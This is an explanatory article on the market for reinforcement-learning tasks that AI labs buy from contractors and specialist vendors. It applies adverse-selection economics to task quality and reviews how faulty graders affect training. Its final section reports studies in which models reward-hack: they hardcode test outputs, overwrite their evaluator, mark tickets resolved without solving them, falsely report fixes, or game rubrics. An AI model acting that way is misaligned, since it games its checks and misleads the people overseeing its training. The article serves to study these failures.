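# Adverse selection in RL training data: who writes the tasks that AI labs buy, and how that affects their quality

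## What labs buy and who makes it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it try a task many times and strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score. AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use it to teach their large language models programming, office work and other computer work. Someone has to write each task and decide how to score it, and the labs buy much of this material from outside suppliers. Its quality is hard to judge in advance, which can lead to what economists call adverse selection. Sellers know how good their goods are but buyers don't, so the better sellers stay away because they can't charge more for better goods.

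### How a task trains a model

Barber and Denain's interview study of the trade, published through the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, gives a spreadsheet exercise as an example. A supplier builds a working copy of Excel and loads a file of raw sales records into it. The model has to create a pivot table (a summary table) that shows revenue by region.

The copy of Excel is the *environment*, the simulated setting in which the model acts. It includes the files and the actions open to the model, such as clicking a cell or typing a formula. A *task* is one assignment inside that environment. It consists of a prompt with the model's instructions and a *grader* that scores the result, here by comparing the model's table with a reference solution. One Excel environment can hold hundreds of tasks, whereas a programming environment often holds only one, because setting up a code repository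 takes little work. People in the industry often use "environment" to mean the tasks as well.

Suppose a lab has its model try the pivot-table task 64 times. Each run, from opening the file to declaring the work finished, is an *attempt*, or rollout, and the record of the model's steps is a trajectory. The runs differ because a language model picks its words and actions partly at random. In some runs the model sums the wrong column, and in others it drops a region. The grader gives 1 to every table that matches the reference and 0 to the rest. If 16 tables match, the *pass rate* is 25 percent. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the steps in the 16 passing attempts become more likely and the steps in the 48 failing ones less likely. The lab repeats this over thousands of tasks.

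GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, takes each attempt's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. At a pass rate of p, a passing attempt gets a weight of √((1−p)/p) and a failing one gets −√(p/(1−p)), so a success counts for more when successes are rare. At a pass rate of 0.25, the weights are +1.73 and −0.58. If all the attempts pass, or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. The same task can therefore be useful to one lab and useless to another whose model is stronger or weaker, and a supplier who cannot run the buyer's model may not know which it will be.

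Much office work has no reference solution. If the prompt also asked for a short note explaining the figures to a sales director, the grader would probably be a second language model working from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The rubric might require the note to name the region with the highest revenue, give figures that agree with the table, and mention any records without a region. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical overview of the field, describes checks that run as code as cheap, objective and hard to game, and rubrics as cheaper to write but easier to exploit. With either kind of grader, training strengthens whatever the grader accepts, which can include reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the work.

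Labs use most of what they buy to train models. An employee of one environment firm told Barber and Denain that requests for training material outnumbered requests for benchmarks, which measure a model without training it, by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Labs also keep successful trajectories and train models to imitate them. The first tasks covered mathematics and programming. Programming tasks are still in heavy demand, and the interviewees saw rapid growth in tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

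### Who makes the tasks

The largest sellers are companies that supply contractors. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing recruit freelancers, including lawyers, doctors and finance professionals, and manage them on a lab's behalf. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis market analysis (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), reports that these contracts typically last at least three months. The contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify how to score them and sometimes grade the model's work. Most of these companies began in job matching or AI interviewing. Quick staffing is still much of what they offer, and one founder mentioned their supply of workers to Barber and Denain.

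Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a report by the technology news site The Information that 茄子 (2026) cites in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

Specialist firms sell environments and tasks as finished products. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of these firms by January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some have overseas developers rebuild the interface of a website such as DoorDash so that a model can practise ordering on it. Others rebuild office software like Slack or Salesforce, and Mechanize concentrates on software engineering tasks. A specialist's own engineers can write both programming tasks and the software around them. For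 accounting or medicine, someone with experience of the profession, again often a contractor, usually has to describe the work and say what counts as a good result. New specialists keep entering the market, including Plato, which raised $16M in October to build simulated jobs (Stanciuc 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

These two kinds of business have become hard to tell apart. Snorkel AI works with tens of thousands of outside experts but mainly sells processed datasets and environments, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026). Its experts design scenarios and scoring criteria, and AI models do much of the checking. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a specialist that had rebuilt hundreds of business applications. Mercor's experts write the tasks and the graders, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the tasks run, according to Riley's *Mercor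 buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Mercor had been a customer of Deeptune, and Foody had personally invested in it four months earlier with a purchase already in mind.

Labs also make tasks themselves. This saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential, and for a subject like AI research, they already employ the people who know it best. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". In-house teams can be made up of contractors, and OpenAI runs a private platform for them called Feather. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI is building its own human-data team to depend less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake.

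Finally, software can produce tasks with little human writing. A program can search the public history of a code repository for a fixed bug, restore it and use the project's own tests as the grader. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-hosting site GitHub. Other programs have a language model invent the task and its setting. Labs can run such programs themselves, and the firm Prime Intellect shares environments openly. But labs may have to pay for raw material. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct startups just to get their private code. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that the training-data firm micro1 plans to spend $1bn on companies' internal data within 12 months.

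Companies that make business software may also contribute, since they know the unusual cases in their own products. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help build environments or tasks, but they do not know the details.

### What the interviews can support

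Labs and their suppliers say little in public about their dealings, so the Epoch AI study is an important source. Barber and Denain spoke with nine people on calls and got text or email input from nine others. Four more people sanity-checked the findings but did not add to them. The 18 contributors worked at environment startups, frontier labs and "neolabs", a loose term for younger model developers such as Cursor. The study attributes most quotations to a role, such as "RL environment founder" or "neolab researcher", instead of a named person. It does not report how many contributors held each role or how they were chosen. Epoch AI published the study in a newsletter that it describes as more opinionated or informal than its other work.

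A sample like this is good for finding out what exists. It can show that labs buy tasks both exclusively and non-exclusively, that founders worry about managing contractors, or that buyers and sellers both recognize a certain price range. Agreement between a buyer and a seller who gain from opposite answers is stronger evidence than agreement among several founders. The study has some of both kinds.

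The interviews can't establish how often tasks are faulty, or whether one kind of supplier makes better tasks than another. Nobody checked a sample of tasks for the study, and percentages can't be estimated from 18 people when we don't know how they were chosen. Many of the interviewees also sell environments, and sellers gain when labs believe that good tasks are scarce and that cheap ones waste money. That belief may still be true, but hearing it from sellers is weak evidence for it. Sellers also don't always know how their products are used. When asked how much customers used the environments for RL and how much for producing solutions for models to imitate, one founder said that this would be "pretty hard to answer".

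### How much labs spend

There are few figures for what labs spend, and they differ widely. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, a figure that Barber and Denain repeat. *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), a market survey by the investment firm Wing VC, estimated in January that Anthropic was spending on the order of tens of millions of dollars a year and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even the top of that range is less than half a billion. The two figures may measure different things, since the first is a sum Anthropic considered spending and the second covers purchases from vendors of coding and computer-use environments. Wing also invests in sellers. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists it among that specialist firm's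 backers, together with insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An investor in sellers has reason to talk the market up, which makes Wing's low estimate somewhat more believable.

Sellers' revenues give a firmer idea of the growth. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports Foody's statement that Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing firm it is much higher than the money received. According to an account relayed by 茄子, Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91 percent of it from AI model developers. That is roughly $560 million from developers in six months, which covers evaluation and other expert work as well as RL tasks.

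The other sellers are smaller. Kourabi and Patel believed in January that Surge had revenue of close to $1 billion a year. 中财网 reports that Snorkel's annualized revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year. Snorkel then raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Fleet, a specialist, grew from $1 million to more than $60 million within about a year, according to a person familiar with its financing talks who spoke to The Information.

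All of this spending is small next to the cost of compute. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). If Anthropic did buy environments at a rate of $1 billion a year, they cost about 6 percent of what it spent on compute and infrastructure over the same period. A lab that trains on a bad task for long can therefore lose more on compute than it paid for the task.

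Labs also care who owns a supplier, because the supplier learns what they are trying to teach their models. Scale AI was once among the largest data contractors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of it, several other labs largely stopped using it so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most. Surge, Mercor and the new specialists took over the work.

The labs buy training data in different ways. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams have driven purchases of environments. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI uses fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more on data overall. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment firms and is often a new firm's first customer. The two analysts think it probably wants many vendors competing so that prices fall. Price competition helps a buyer who can tell good tasks from bad ones. A lab that orders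 ten thousand spreadsheet tasks knows the price of each, but someone has to work through the tasks to find out whether the reference solutions are right. The difficulty of judging quality may affect which suppliers stay in the market.

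## Why poor tasks can drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains adverse selection using the example of used cars. An owner learns a car's faults by driving it, while a buyer knows only that some used cars are bad ("lemons" in American slang). Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. Owners of good cars can't get what their cars are worth, so many choose not to sell.

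The problem can arise at two points in the market for RL tasks, because labs buy from vendors and vendors buy from the people who write the tasks.

### What a lab pays when it can't see quality

Take a market with two kinds of vendor and some invented numbers. A sound task costs $2,000 to make and is worth $4,000 to the lab. A poor task costs $300 and is worth $500. The lab knows the share of tasks that are sound, s, but not which ones they are. The most it will pay for any task is the average worth:

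price = 4,000s + 500(1 − s) = 500 + 3,500s

If half the tasks are sound, the price is $2,250, and careful vendors stay because they earn $250 on each task. If 40 percent are sound, the price is $1,900. Careful vendors lose $100 on each task, so they leave. The break-even share of sound tasks is 1,500/3,500, or about 43 percent. Once only poor tasks are left, the lab will pay no more than $500. Poor tasks still sell for between $300 and $500, but nobody makes sound ones, although each would have created $2,000 of value. Lecture notes from MIT give a similar example with cars, in which the good ones disappear once lemons exceed 40 percent.

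Even when the share of sound tasks starts well above 43 percent, it can still fall. At 80 percent the price is $3,300, so a vendor makes a profit of $1,300 on a sound task and $3,000 on a poor one. Unlike the owner of a used car, who can do little about its quality, a vendor decides how carefully to make its tasks. If a vendor with 1 percent of the market switched from poor tasks to sound ones, the average price would rise by $35, while its own costs would rise by $1,700 a task. As Akerlof points out, when buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to other sellers.

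With many grades of quality, the market can fail completely. In Akerlof's example, quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at x and buyers value it at 1.5x, so every car has a price that would suit both sides. But at any single price p, only the owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer, less than the price. If the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them and buyers face the same shortfall at the new price, so no cars sell.

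The 43 percent threshold assumes that a poor task is worth something, but a task whose grader accepts wrong answers may do harm in training. If a poor task were worth −$500, careful vendors would leave whenever less than 56 percent of tasks were sound, and the lab would then have no reason to buy anything.

Akerlof's argument also requires sellers to know more than buyers. When both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality, the cars still sell. Task vendors know some things that labs don't, such as whether anyone has worked through the reference solution. But a lab may know more than the vendor about whether a task is too easy or too hard for its model. Adverse selection can therefore explain a market full of careless reference solutions, but not tasks of the wrong difficulty.

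### Which experts accept the pay

A vendor has a similar problem when it hires. It can read an applicant's CV but doesn't yet know how well they write tasks, and the applicant usually has other ways to earn money.

The standard account of how people sort themselves between jobs comes from a 1951 paper by the economist A. D. Roy, in which people choose between hunting rabbits and fishing. Williams (2015) explains in *Self-selection* that the question is whether the people best suited to fishing will choose to fish. They may not, because people choose the job in which their own skills earn the most, so the best fisherman will hunt if hunting pays him more. Similarly, a surgeon who would write excellent medical tasks may stay in surgery.

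Andrew Weiss argued in *Job Queues and Layoffs in Labor Markets with Flexible Wages* (1980; reprinted in a later collection as Weiss, Akerlof and Yellen, 1986) that if abler people hold out for higher wages and an employer can't judge ability precisely, a higher offer raises the expected ability of whoever accepts. He gave an example from 1975, when the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center planned to lay off 10 percent of its workforce. The workers voted to take a 10 percent pay cut instead, but management refused on the grounds that "the best workers would quit."

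Suppose, again with invented numbers, that task writers fall into four groups of equal size. They could earn $60, $120, $240 and $480 an hour in their best alternative work, and 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent of their tasks, respectively, are sound. The vendor offers everyone the same hourly rate and hires at random from those who accept. At $150 an hour, only the two groups with the lowest alternative pay accept, and 57.5 percent of their tasks are sound. At $250, the third group also accepts, and the share of sound tasks rises to 65 percent. At $500, everyone accepts, and the share reaches 71.25 percent.

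All of this assumes that outside wages rise with skill at writing tasks. The table keeps the same four groups and outside wages but changes how often each group's tasks are sound.

| Hourly pay | Skill rises with outside wage (50, 65, 80, 90%) | Skill unrelated to outside wage (71.25% in every group) | Skill falls with outside wage (90, 80, 65, 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 57.5% sound | 71.25% sound | 85% sound |
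| $250 | 65% sound | 71.25% sound | 78.3% sound |
| $500 | 71.25% sound | 71.25% sound | 71.25% sound |

Paying more does not improve the vendor's tasks if writers' skill is unrelated to their outside wages, and it makes the tasks worse if skill falls as outside wages rise.

The assumption that better task writers can earn more in other work has some basis, since knowing a profession well should help with both jobs. But a partner at a law firm may earn a high wage by bringing in clients, which doesn't help with writing a rubric. A good task writer also has to imagine how a model could satisfy the grader without doing the work, and few professions pay for that skill. Wages also differ between countries for people of equal ability. And a salaried accountant with a free evening may have no other paid work available for those hours, however high the salary.

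The strength of the relationship matters too. Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, derives the exact condition for a version of Roy's model in which skills follow a normal distribution. Applied to task writing, it says that the people who choose to write tasks will be worse at it than average if

ρ > σ(tasks) / σ(profession)

Here ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of what people could earn from writing tasks and what they could earn in their profession, and each σ is the spread of one of those logarithms. If earnings from tasks vary half as much as earnings in the profession, task writing draws people who are below average at it only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin show that people who choose a job are better at it than average if its pay varies with skill and the skills for the two jobs are unrelated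 or negatively related.

If a vendor pays everyone the same hourly rate, people who write good tasks earn no more per hour than people who write poor ones. If the better writers tend to earn even slightly more in other jobs, the vendor will attract a pool of below-average skill. Paying more for better tasks attracts people who know that they write them well.

Raising the rate for everyone can be an expensive way to improve quality, even where the assumption holds. Suppose a task takes 12 hours to write, and a sound task is still worth $4,000 and a poor one $500. Someone from the $240 group costs at least $2,880 per task and produces tasks worth $3,300 on average, so they are worth hiring. But a vendor that can't tell them apart from the two lower groups has to pay everyone the same rate. Tasks from all three groups together are worth only $2,775 on average, less than the $2,880 the vendor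 would have to pay for each. The vendor therefore offers less, and the $240 group stays away.

Raising pay from $150 to $250 an hour would add $1,200 to the cost of each task and about $260 to its average value. The raise is worthwhile only if a sound task is worth at least $16,000 more than a poor one. The $60 writers are the best value here if the vendor can hire them at $60, since their tasks cost $720 and are worth $2,250 on average. The $240 writers are better value only when a sound task is worth over $7,200 more than a poor one. So low pay can reduce the share of sound tasks and still be good value, depending on what a faulty task costs the lab. Which of these cases is realistic depends partly on what professionals actually earn from this work.

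### Weak writers or hurried ones

A buyer can't tell from a bad batch of tasks whether the vendor hired weak writers or good writers who hurried. Hiring weak writers because the good ones turned down the pay is adverse selection, and it happens before any work begins. Hurrying is moral hazard. A contractor on an hourly rate may be able to check a reference solution but not do it because nobody is watching.

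Testing applicants helps against adverse selection, but a skilled writer can pass the test and cut corners later. Closer supervision helps against that moral hazard, though it won't turn a weak writer into a good one. Higher pay might help with both problems. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) argue that firms for which shirking is especially costly will pay more than other firms, since a well-paid worker has more to lose from dismissal. If a vendor raised its rate and got better tasks, it wouldn't know whether it had attracted better people or got more effort from the same ones.

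In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) measured the two effects separately in a field experiment. He hired 3,030 people through Prolific, a website for short online jobs, to type up handwritten text for five minutes. They did not learn it was an experiment until they had finished. Everyone received $1 for taking the job. A control group also earned 3 cents for each correct sentence. People in the other 17 groups chose between this piece rate and a fixed payment, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.75 depending on the group. After they had chosen, but before they began typing, Herbst gave a random subset of those on lower fixed payments a surprise raise to $1.75.

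The raise let Herbst compare people who had accepted different offers but now all earned $21. Those who had accepted $3 an hour or less produced typing worth $5.65 an hour. Those who had accepted between $3.60 and $9.60 produced $6.93, and those who had accepted $10.80 or more produced $7.47. Since their pay was now the same, the difference comes from who had accepted which offer. He estimates that a 10 percent higher hourly offer attracts a marginal worker (someone the extra money just persuades) whose productivity is higher by 1.57 percent of the average.

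To measure moral hazard, Herbst compared whole groups, including the people who had turned down the fixed payment. The offers were assigned at random, so the groups should have been equally able at the start. Average output was $8.12 an hour in the control group and $7.77 in the groups offered $10.80 or more, where most people chose hourly pay. Adjusting for how many people accepted each offer, he estimates that hourly pay lowered a person's output by $0.51 an hour, or 6.39 percent of the average. The standard error is $0.21, and controlling for employment and demographics reduces the estimate to $0.37. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract is in the AEA RCT Registry (2024), had slightly smaller estimates of 6.32 percent for moral hazard and 1.44 percent for selection.

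The selection effect remained when Herbst controlled for experience on the platform, employment and demographics, so an employer who screened applicants on those records would still have faced it. Higher offers attracted faster typists, but the surprise raise had no detectable effect on their output. That is some evidence against the idea that higher pay reduces shirking, though people have little reason to fear losing a five-minute job. Prolific's clients can reject bad work, which hurts a worker's rating, but higher pay doesn't make that threat much stronger.

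Adverse selection did mild damage to this market. Herbst calculates that 59 percent of workers would have hourly contracts if employers knew how productive each person was, compared with 54 percent under adverse selection. Like the $240 task writers, the workers it excludes would be worth hiring, but not at a rate that the employer also has to pay to everyone less productive.

These results may carry over only partly to RL tasks. The output measure counts every completed sentence, including those with mistakes, and people completed about 22 sentences on average but got only about 18 right. The main estimates therefore reflect speed more than accuracy, and a vendor of RL tasks needs accuracy. The typists were also choosing between two ways of being paid for the same job, while an expert chooses between writing tasks and working in a profession.

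The invented example of task writers also assumes stronger selection than Herbst found. If his estimate held for larger changes in pay, doubling the offer would attract a marginal worker who was more productive by about 11 percent of the average. In the example, each doubling of the outside wage raises the success rate by 14 to 21 percent of the average. Herbst expects adverse selection to cost more where more money is at stake, but says it could cost less where employers can monitor output or adjust contracts over time.

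### What stops the decline

Many markets survive even though buyers can't easily judge quality. Akerlof mentions that guarantees, brand names and professional licences can reassure buyers. He suggests that restaurant chains do well beside highways because travellers don't know the local restaurants and can rely on the chain for a decent hamburger. He also points out that merchants who can recognize and vouch for quality can profit from the difference between what a good car is worth to its owner and to a buyer. A task vendor that is good at spotting good writers can profit in the same way.

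A lab can also inspect tasks before it pays. In the earlier example, 40 percent of tasks are sound and careful vendors leave the market. Suppose the lab has a free test that passes every sound task and rejects 80 percent of the poor ones (these numbers are also invented). Then 77 percent of the tasks that pass are sound, and the lab can pay about $3,190 for each. A careful vendor makes a profit of about $1,190 per task. A careless vendor gets paid for only one task in five, so its profit averages about $340 per task it makes.

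A weaker test that rejects only half the poor tasks helps less. The price is then $2,500, so careful vendors earn $500 a task and can stay in the market. But careless vendors average $950 a task, so vendors still have a reason to do careless work.

The prospect of future orders may keep a vendor honest where inspection misses faults. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analyses how repeat purchases can enforce a promise that no court enforces. The price has to be far enough above the costs a seller could avoid or recover that the seller would lose more from missing future sales than it would gain by cheating. This usually means a price above the perfectly competitive level, which gives the seller extra profit to lose. Spending on advertising or firm-specific assets can also be a good sign, according to Klein and Leffler, because a firm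 has more reason to make that investment if it expects to keep its customers.

The necessary profit margin can be calculated from the earlier costs. A vendor saves $1,700 by secretly delivering a poor task instead of a sound one. Suppose it gets a similar order every quarter and values the lab's future business at five times one quarter's profit. If the lab always finds out and stops buying, the vendor does better by being honest only if five times the profit on a sound task exceeds $1,700. The profit must therefore be more than $340, and the price more than $2,340.

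If the lab has only a one-in-four chance of tracing the fault to the vendor, it has to pay at least $3,360 for a task before the threat of lost business alone will keep the vendor honest. At one in ten, the minimum is $5,400, which is more than a sound task is worth to the lab, so no price the lab would willingly pay is high enough.

Tracing faults is difficult when one training run mixes tasks from a dozen vendors. If the resulting model performs poorly, the cause could be any vendor's tasks or the lab's own training methods. The lab could remove one vendor's tasks and train again, but that means paying for the compute again, and small differences between runs may be due to chance. Some faults also look like success, because a grader that accepts wrong answers raises the pass rate.

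Rogerson (1981) studies reputation under similar conditions, in markets where buyers may misjudge a product's quality even after using it. MacLeod, surveying research on contract enforcement, finds that how well repeat purchasing works depends heavily on the kind of good, and that pay for performance and better legal enforcement can often be more effective.

Labs have some advantages over the buyer of a used car. They can record which vendor supplied each task, though a new vendor has no track record. Their staff can also read the model's attempts to see whether the grader scored them correctly, which catches some faults without a second training run. But labs are secretive about their suppliers, so they may not hear about each other's bad experiences with a vendor. Where individual research teams do the buying, as at Google DeepMind, one team may not even hear about another's.

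Hard bargaining further weakens a vendor's incentive to protect its reputation. If a lab makes a dozen vendors compete until a task sells for little more than the $2,000 it costs to make properly, a vendor that cheats has almost no future profit to lose.

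## What faulty tasks do to a trained model

In the previous section's examples, a poor task was worth $500 to the lab, or −$500 if training on it did harm. Which value is more realistic depends mostly on the kind of fault. If the grader makes random mistakes, the model usually still learns, but more slowly. If the grader accepts a trick that the model can find and repeat, the model may learn the trick instead of learning to do the task.

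### How a wrong score changes the model

If a task's tests pass a hack, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as a real solution. Under GRPO, an attempt's weight is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug in a program. Two of them fix it. A third is a hack that recognizes the inputs used in the tests and returns the expected outputs without fixing anything. The other five fail. If the tests don't catch the hack, three attempts get a reward of 1 and five get 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the hack and the two real solutions each get a weight of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29.

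The table shows how the weights change with the grader's mistakes.

| What the grader does | Real solutions | Hack | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores all eight attempts correctly | +1.73 each | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accepts the hack | +1.29 each | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Rejects the hack and one real solution | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Accepts the hack when no attempt solves the task | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |

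In the third row, the grader might reject a good solution because a test checks for an exact error message that wasn't in the prompt. Training then makes that solution less likely, just as it does with the failed attempts. If the grader rejected both solutions, the model would learn nothing from the task.

The fourth row, an impossible task with a weak grader, is the worst case. Hacks are reinforced most strongly when the model can't do the task honestly, so an impossible task can do more harm than a feasible one with the same grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. In one of them, models could overwrite the program that evaluated them, and they learned to hack most readily when honest reward was scarce. Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 99.9 percent of attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the problems.

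Training can also reinforce habits that merely accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a trait correlated with the quality of a model's actions. Over repeated GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. So if a model's hacks tend to come with false reports that the bug is fixed, a weak grader that rewards the hacks could make the false reports more common too.

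### What models learn from broken environments

A grader can also give the wrong score because the software around it is broken. In a June 2026 guest post, *I Don’t Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, Auriel W lists faults she keeps seeing. She has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models and has looked through thousands of trajectories over five years.

One example is a sales agent that works in a copy of a customer database. Under heavy load, the database returns information that is several minutes old, and the agent loses reward for decisions that were sensible given that information. After enough of these episodes, it learns to send customers marketing emails instead of following the correct workflow.

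Other faults reward the wrong thing. If a programming task checks only whether the tests pass, the model learns to read the tests and copy their expected outputs into the code. If a customer support task gives a reward whenever a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved", the model learns to click "resolve" without solving the customer's problem. Like the hack in the table, both tricks earn the reward every time.

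Some environments don't reset completely between attempts. An expense report left over from one attempt might make the next one pass without any work, or fail despite good work. The model then gets rewarded or punished for things it didn't do. Unless it finds a way to exploit the leftovers, this acts more like random noise in training than like a reward for cheating.

An environment can also look fake. In *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, Auriel gives the example of business software filled with nonsense email addresses. She writes that some models that notice search the web for the answer, because they recognize the open-source project behind the task, while others game the rubric or make little effort. Training reinforces whichever of these reactions the grader accepts. Even if the grader rejects them all, the lab has collected few attempts that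 resemble real work.

Her list includes some less obvious faults:

- If a slow request returns a default value instead of an error, the model never learns to try again.
- If the grader rounds scores so that excellent and mediocre attempts get the same reward, the model has no reason to prefer the excellent ones.
- If all the practice data is tidy, the model may fail on real records with typos and missing fields.
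- If the environment offers a button that the real product lacks, the model learns to rely on it.

Auriel W recommends fixing an environment before doing anything else if it fails more than 5 percent of the time. This is a rule of thumb, and she doesn't measure how much any of these faults lowers a model's performance. But her experience is on the buyers' side, so she has less to gain than a vendor from persuading labs that bad environments are very harmful.

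### How much error training tolerates

Researchers have measured the damage mostly by adding errors to the graders of mathematics and programming tasks. For random errors, the theory is simple. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad attempts and wrongly rejects 20 percent of good ones. A good attempt then passes 80 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent of the time. The difference, often called J, is

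J = 1 − false acceptances − false rejections = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

As long as J is positive, good attempts score better on average and the model should still improve, though more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this on programming tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, and the results broadly matched the theory. But the type of error also mattered. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with a clean grader. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

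Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In another study in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent when the rewards were correct. But training collapsed for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 30 percent of the rewards flipped.

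Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that training a model to program can tolerate some grading errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises, each with three tests, and evaluated it on 90 others with a correct grader. In the main experiment they sometimes reversed every test result for all the attempts in a group. With up to 20 percent of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89 percent it reached with correct grading. At 30 percent it lost about 2 points, and from 40 percent the losses were large. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval with 20 percent of groups reversed is wide, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

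Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every weight. If this happens with probability q, the average weight is (1 − 2q) times the correct one, so at 20 percent noise it is still 60 percent of the correct weight. Reversing individual attempts lowered the score more. With 10 percent of attempts reversed, the best score was 86.4 percent, compared with 89.1 percent when the same share of whole groups was reversed and 90.0 percent with no noise.

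Plesner and colleagues chose at random which groups to reverse each time an exercise came up, so the same exercise was usually graded correctly on other occasions. By contrast, a purchased task with a wrong reference solution gives the same wrong score every time. The researchers say their controlled experiments don't cover such persistent blind spots. All three are affiliated with Handshake AI, which sells training data and may benefit if labs accept imperfect graders.

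In a more realistic experiment, a language model judged the code by predicting whether it would pass the tests, instead of running them. The trained model's best score was 87.1 percent with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 percent with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 48.7 percent before training. Each result comes from a single run.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied persistent errors, starting with a mathematics dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that models could learn from entirely wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated the answers, which were all supposed to be wrong, but at least 16 percent were correct. When Zhu and Kang removed these and trained the same model on the rest, it scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower than after training on correct answers. It did no better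 than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

The model earned more reward when trained on the wrong answers than on the right ones, because the wrong answers were mistakes it already tended to make and could easily reproduce. A lab that watched only the training reward would have thought the run was going well. The loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from about 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent, and five modified training algorithms failed to remove it.

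Zhu and Kang's second experiment used tasks closer to what a lab buys, because people had made the mistakes in them. They took 600 tasks in which a model translates a question into a database query, and found that 372 (62 percent) needed correction. Training on the original tasks produced accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower than training on the corrected ones, across five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters. Ordinary human errors can therefore do noticeable damage even to large models, but most of the tasks in this dataset were faulty, and a vendor that gets one reference solution in ten wrong may do much less damage.

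Random rewards can still raise a model's test score, but the effect seems to depend on the model and the test. In 2025, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on a newer mathematics exam. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to data contamination, saying the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, can complete the text for 54.6 percent of them, while Llama-3.1-8B can do so for only 3.8 percent.

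*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly traces the gains to shortcuts inside the network that retrieve memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. But under any of these explanations, random rewards bring out something the model already had, so a lab that wants to teach a model unfamiliar work still needs correct rewards.

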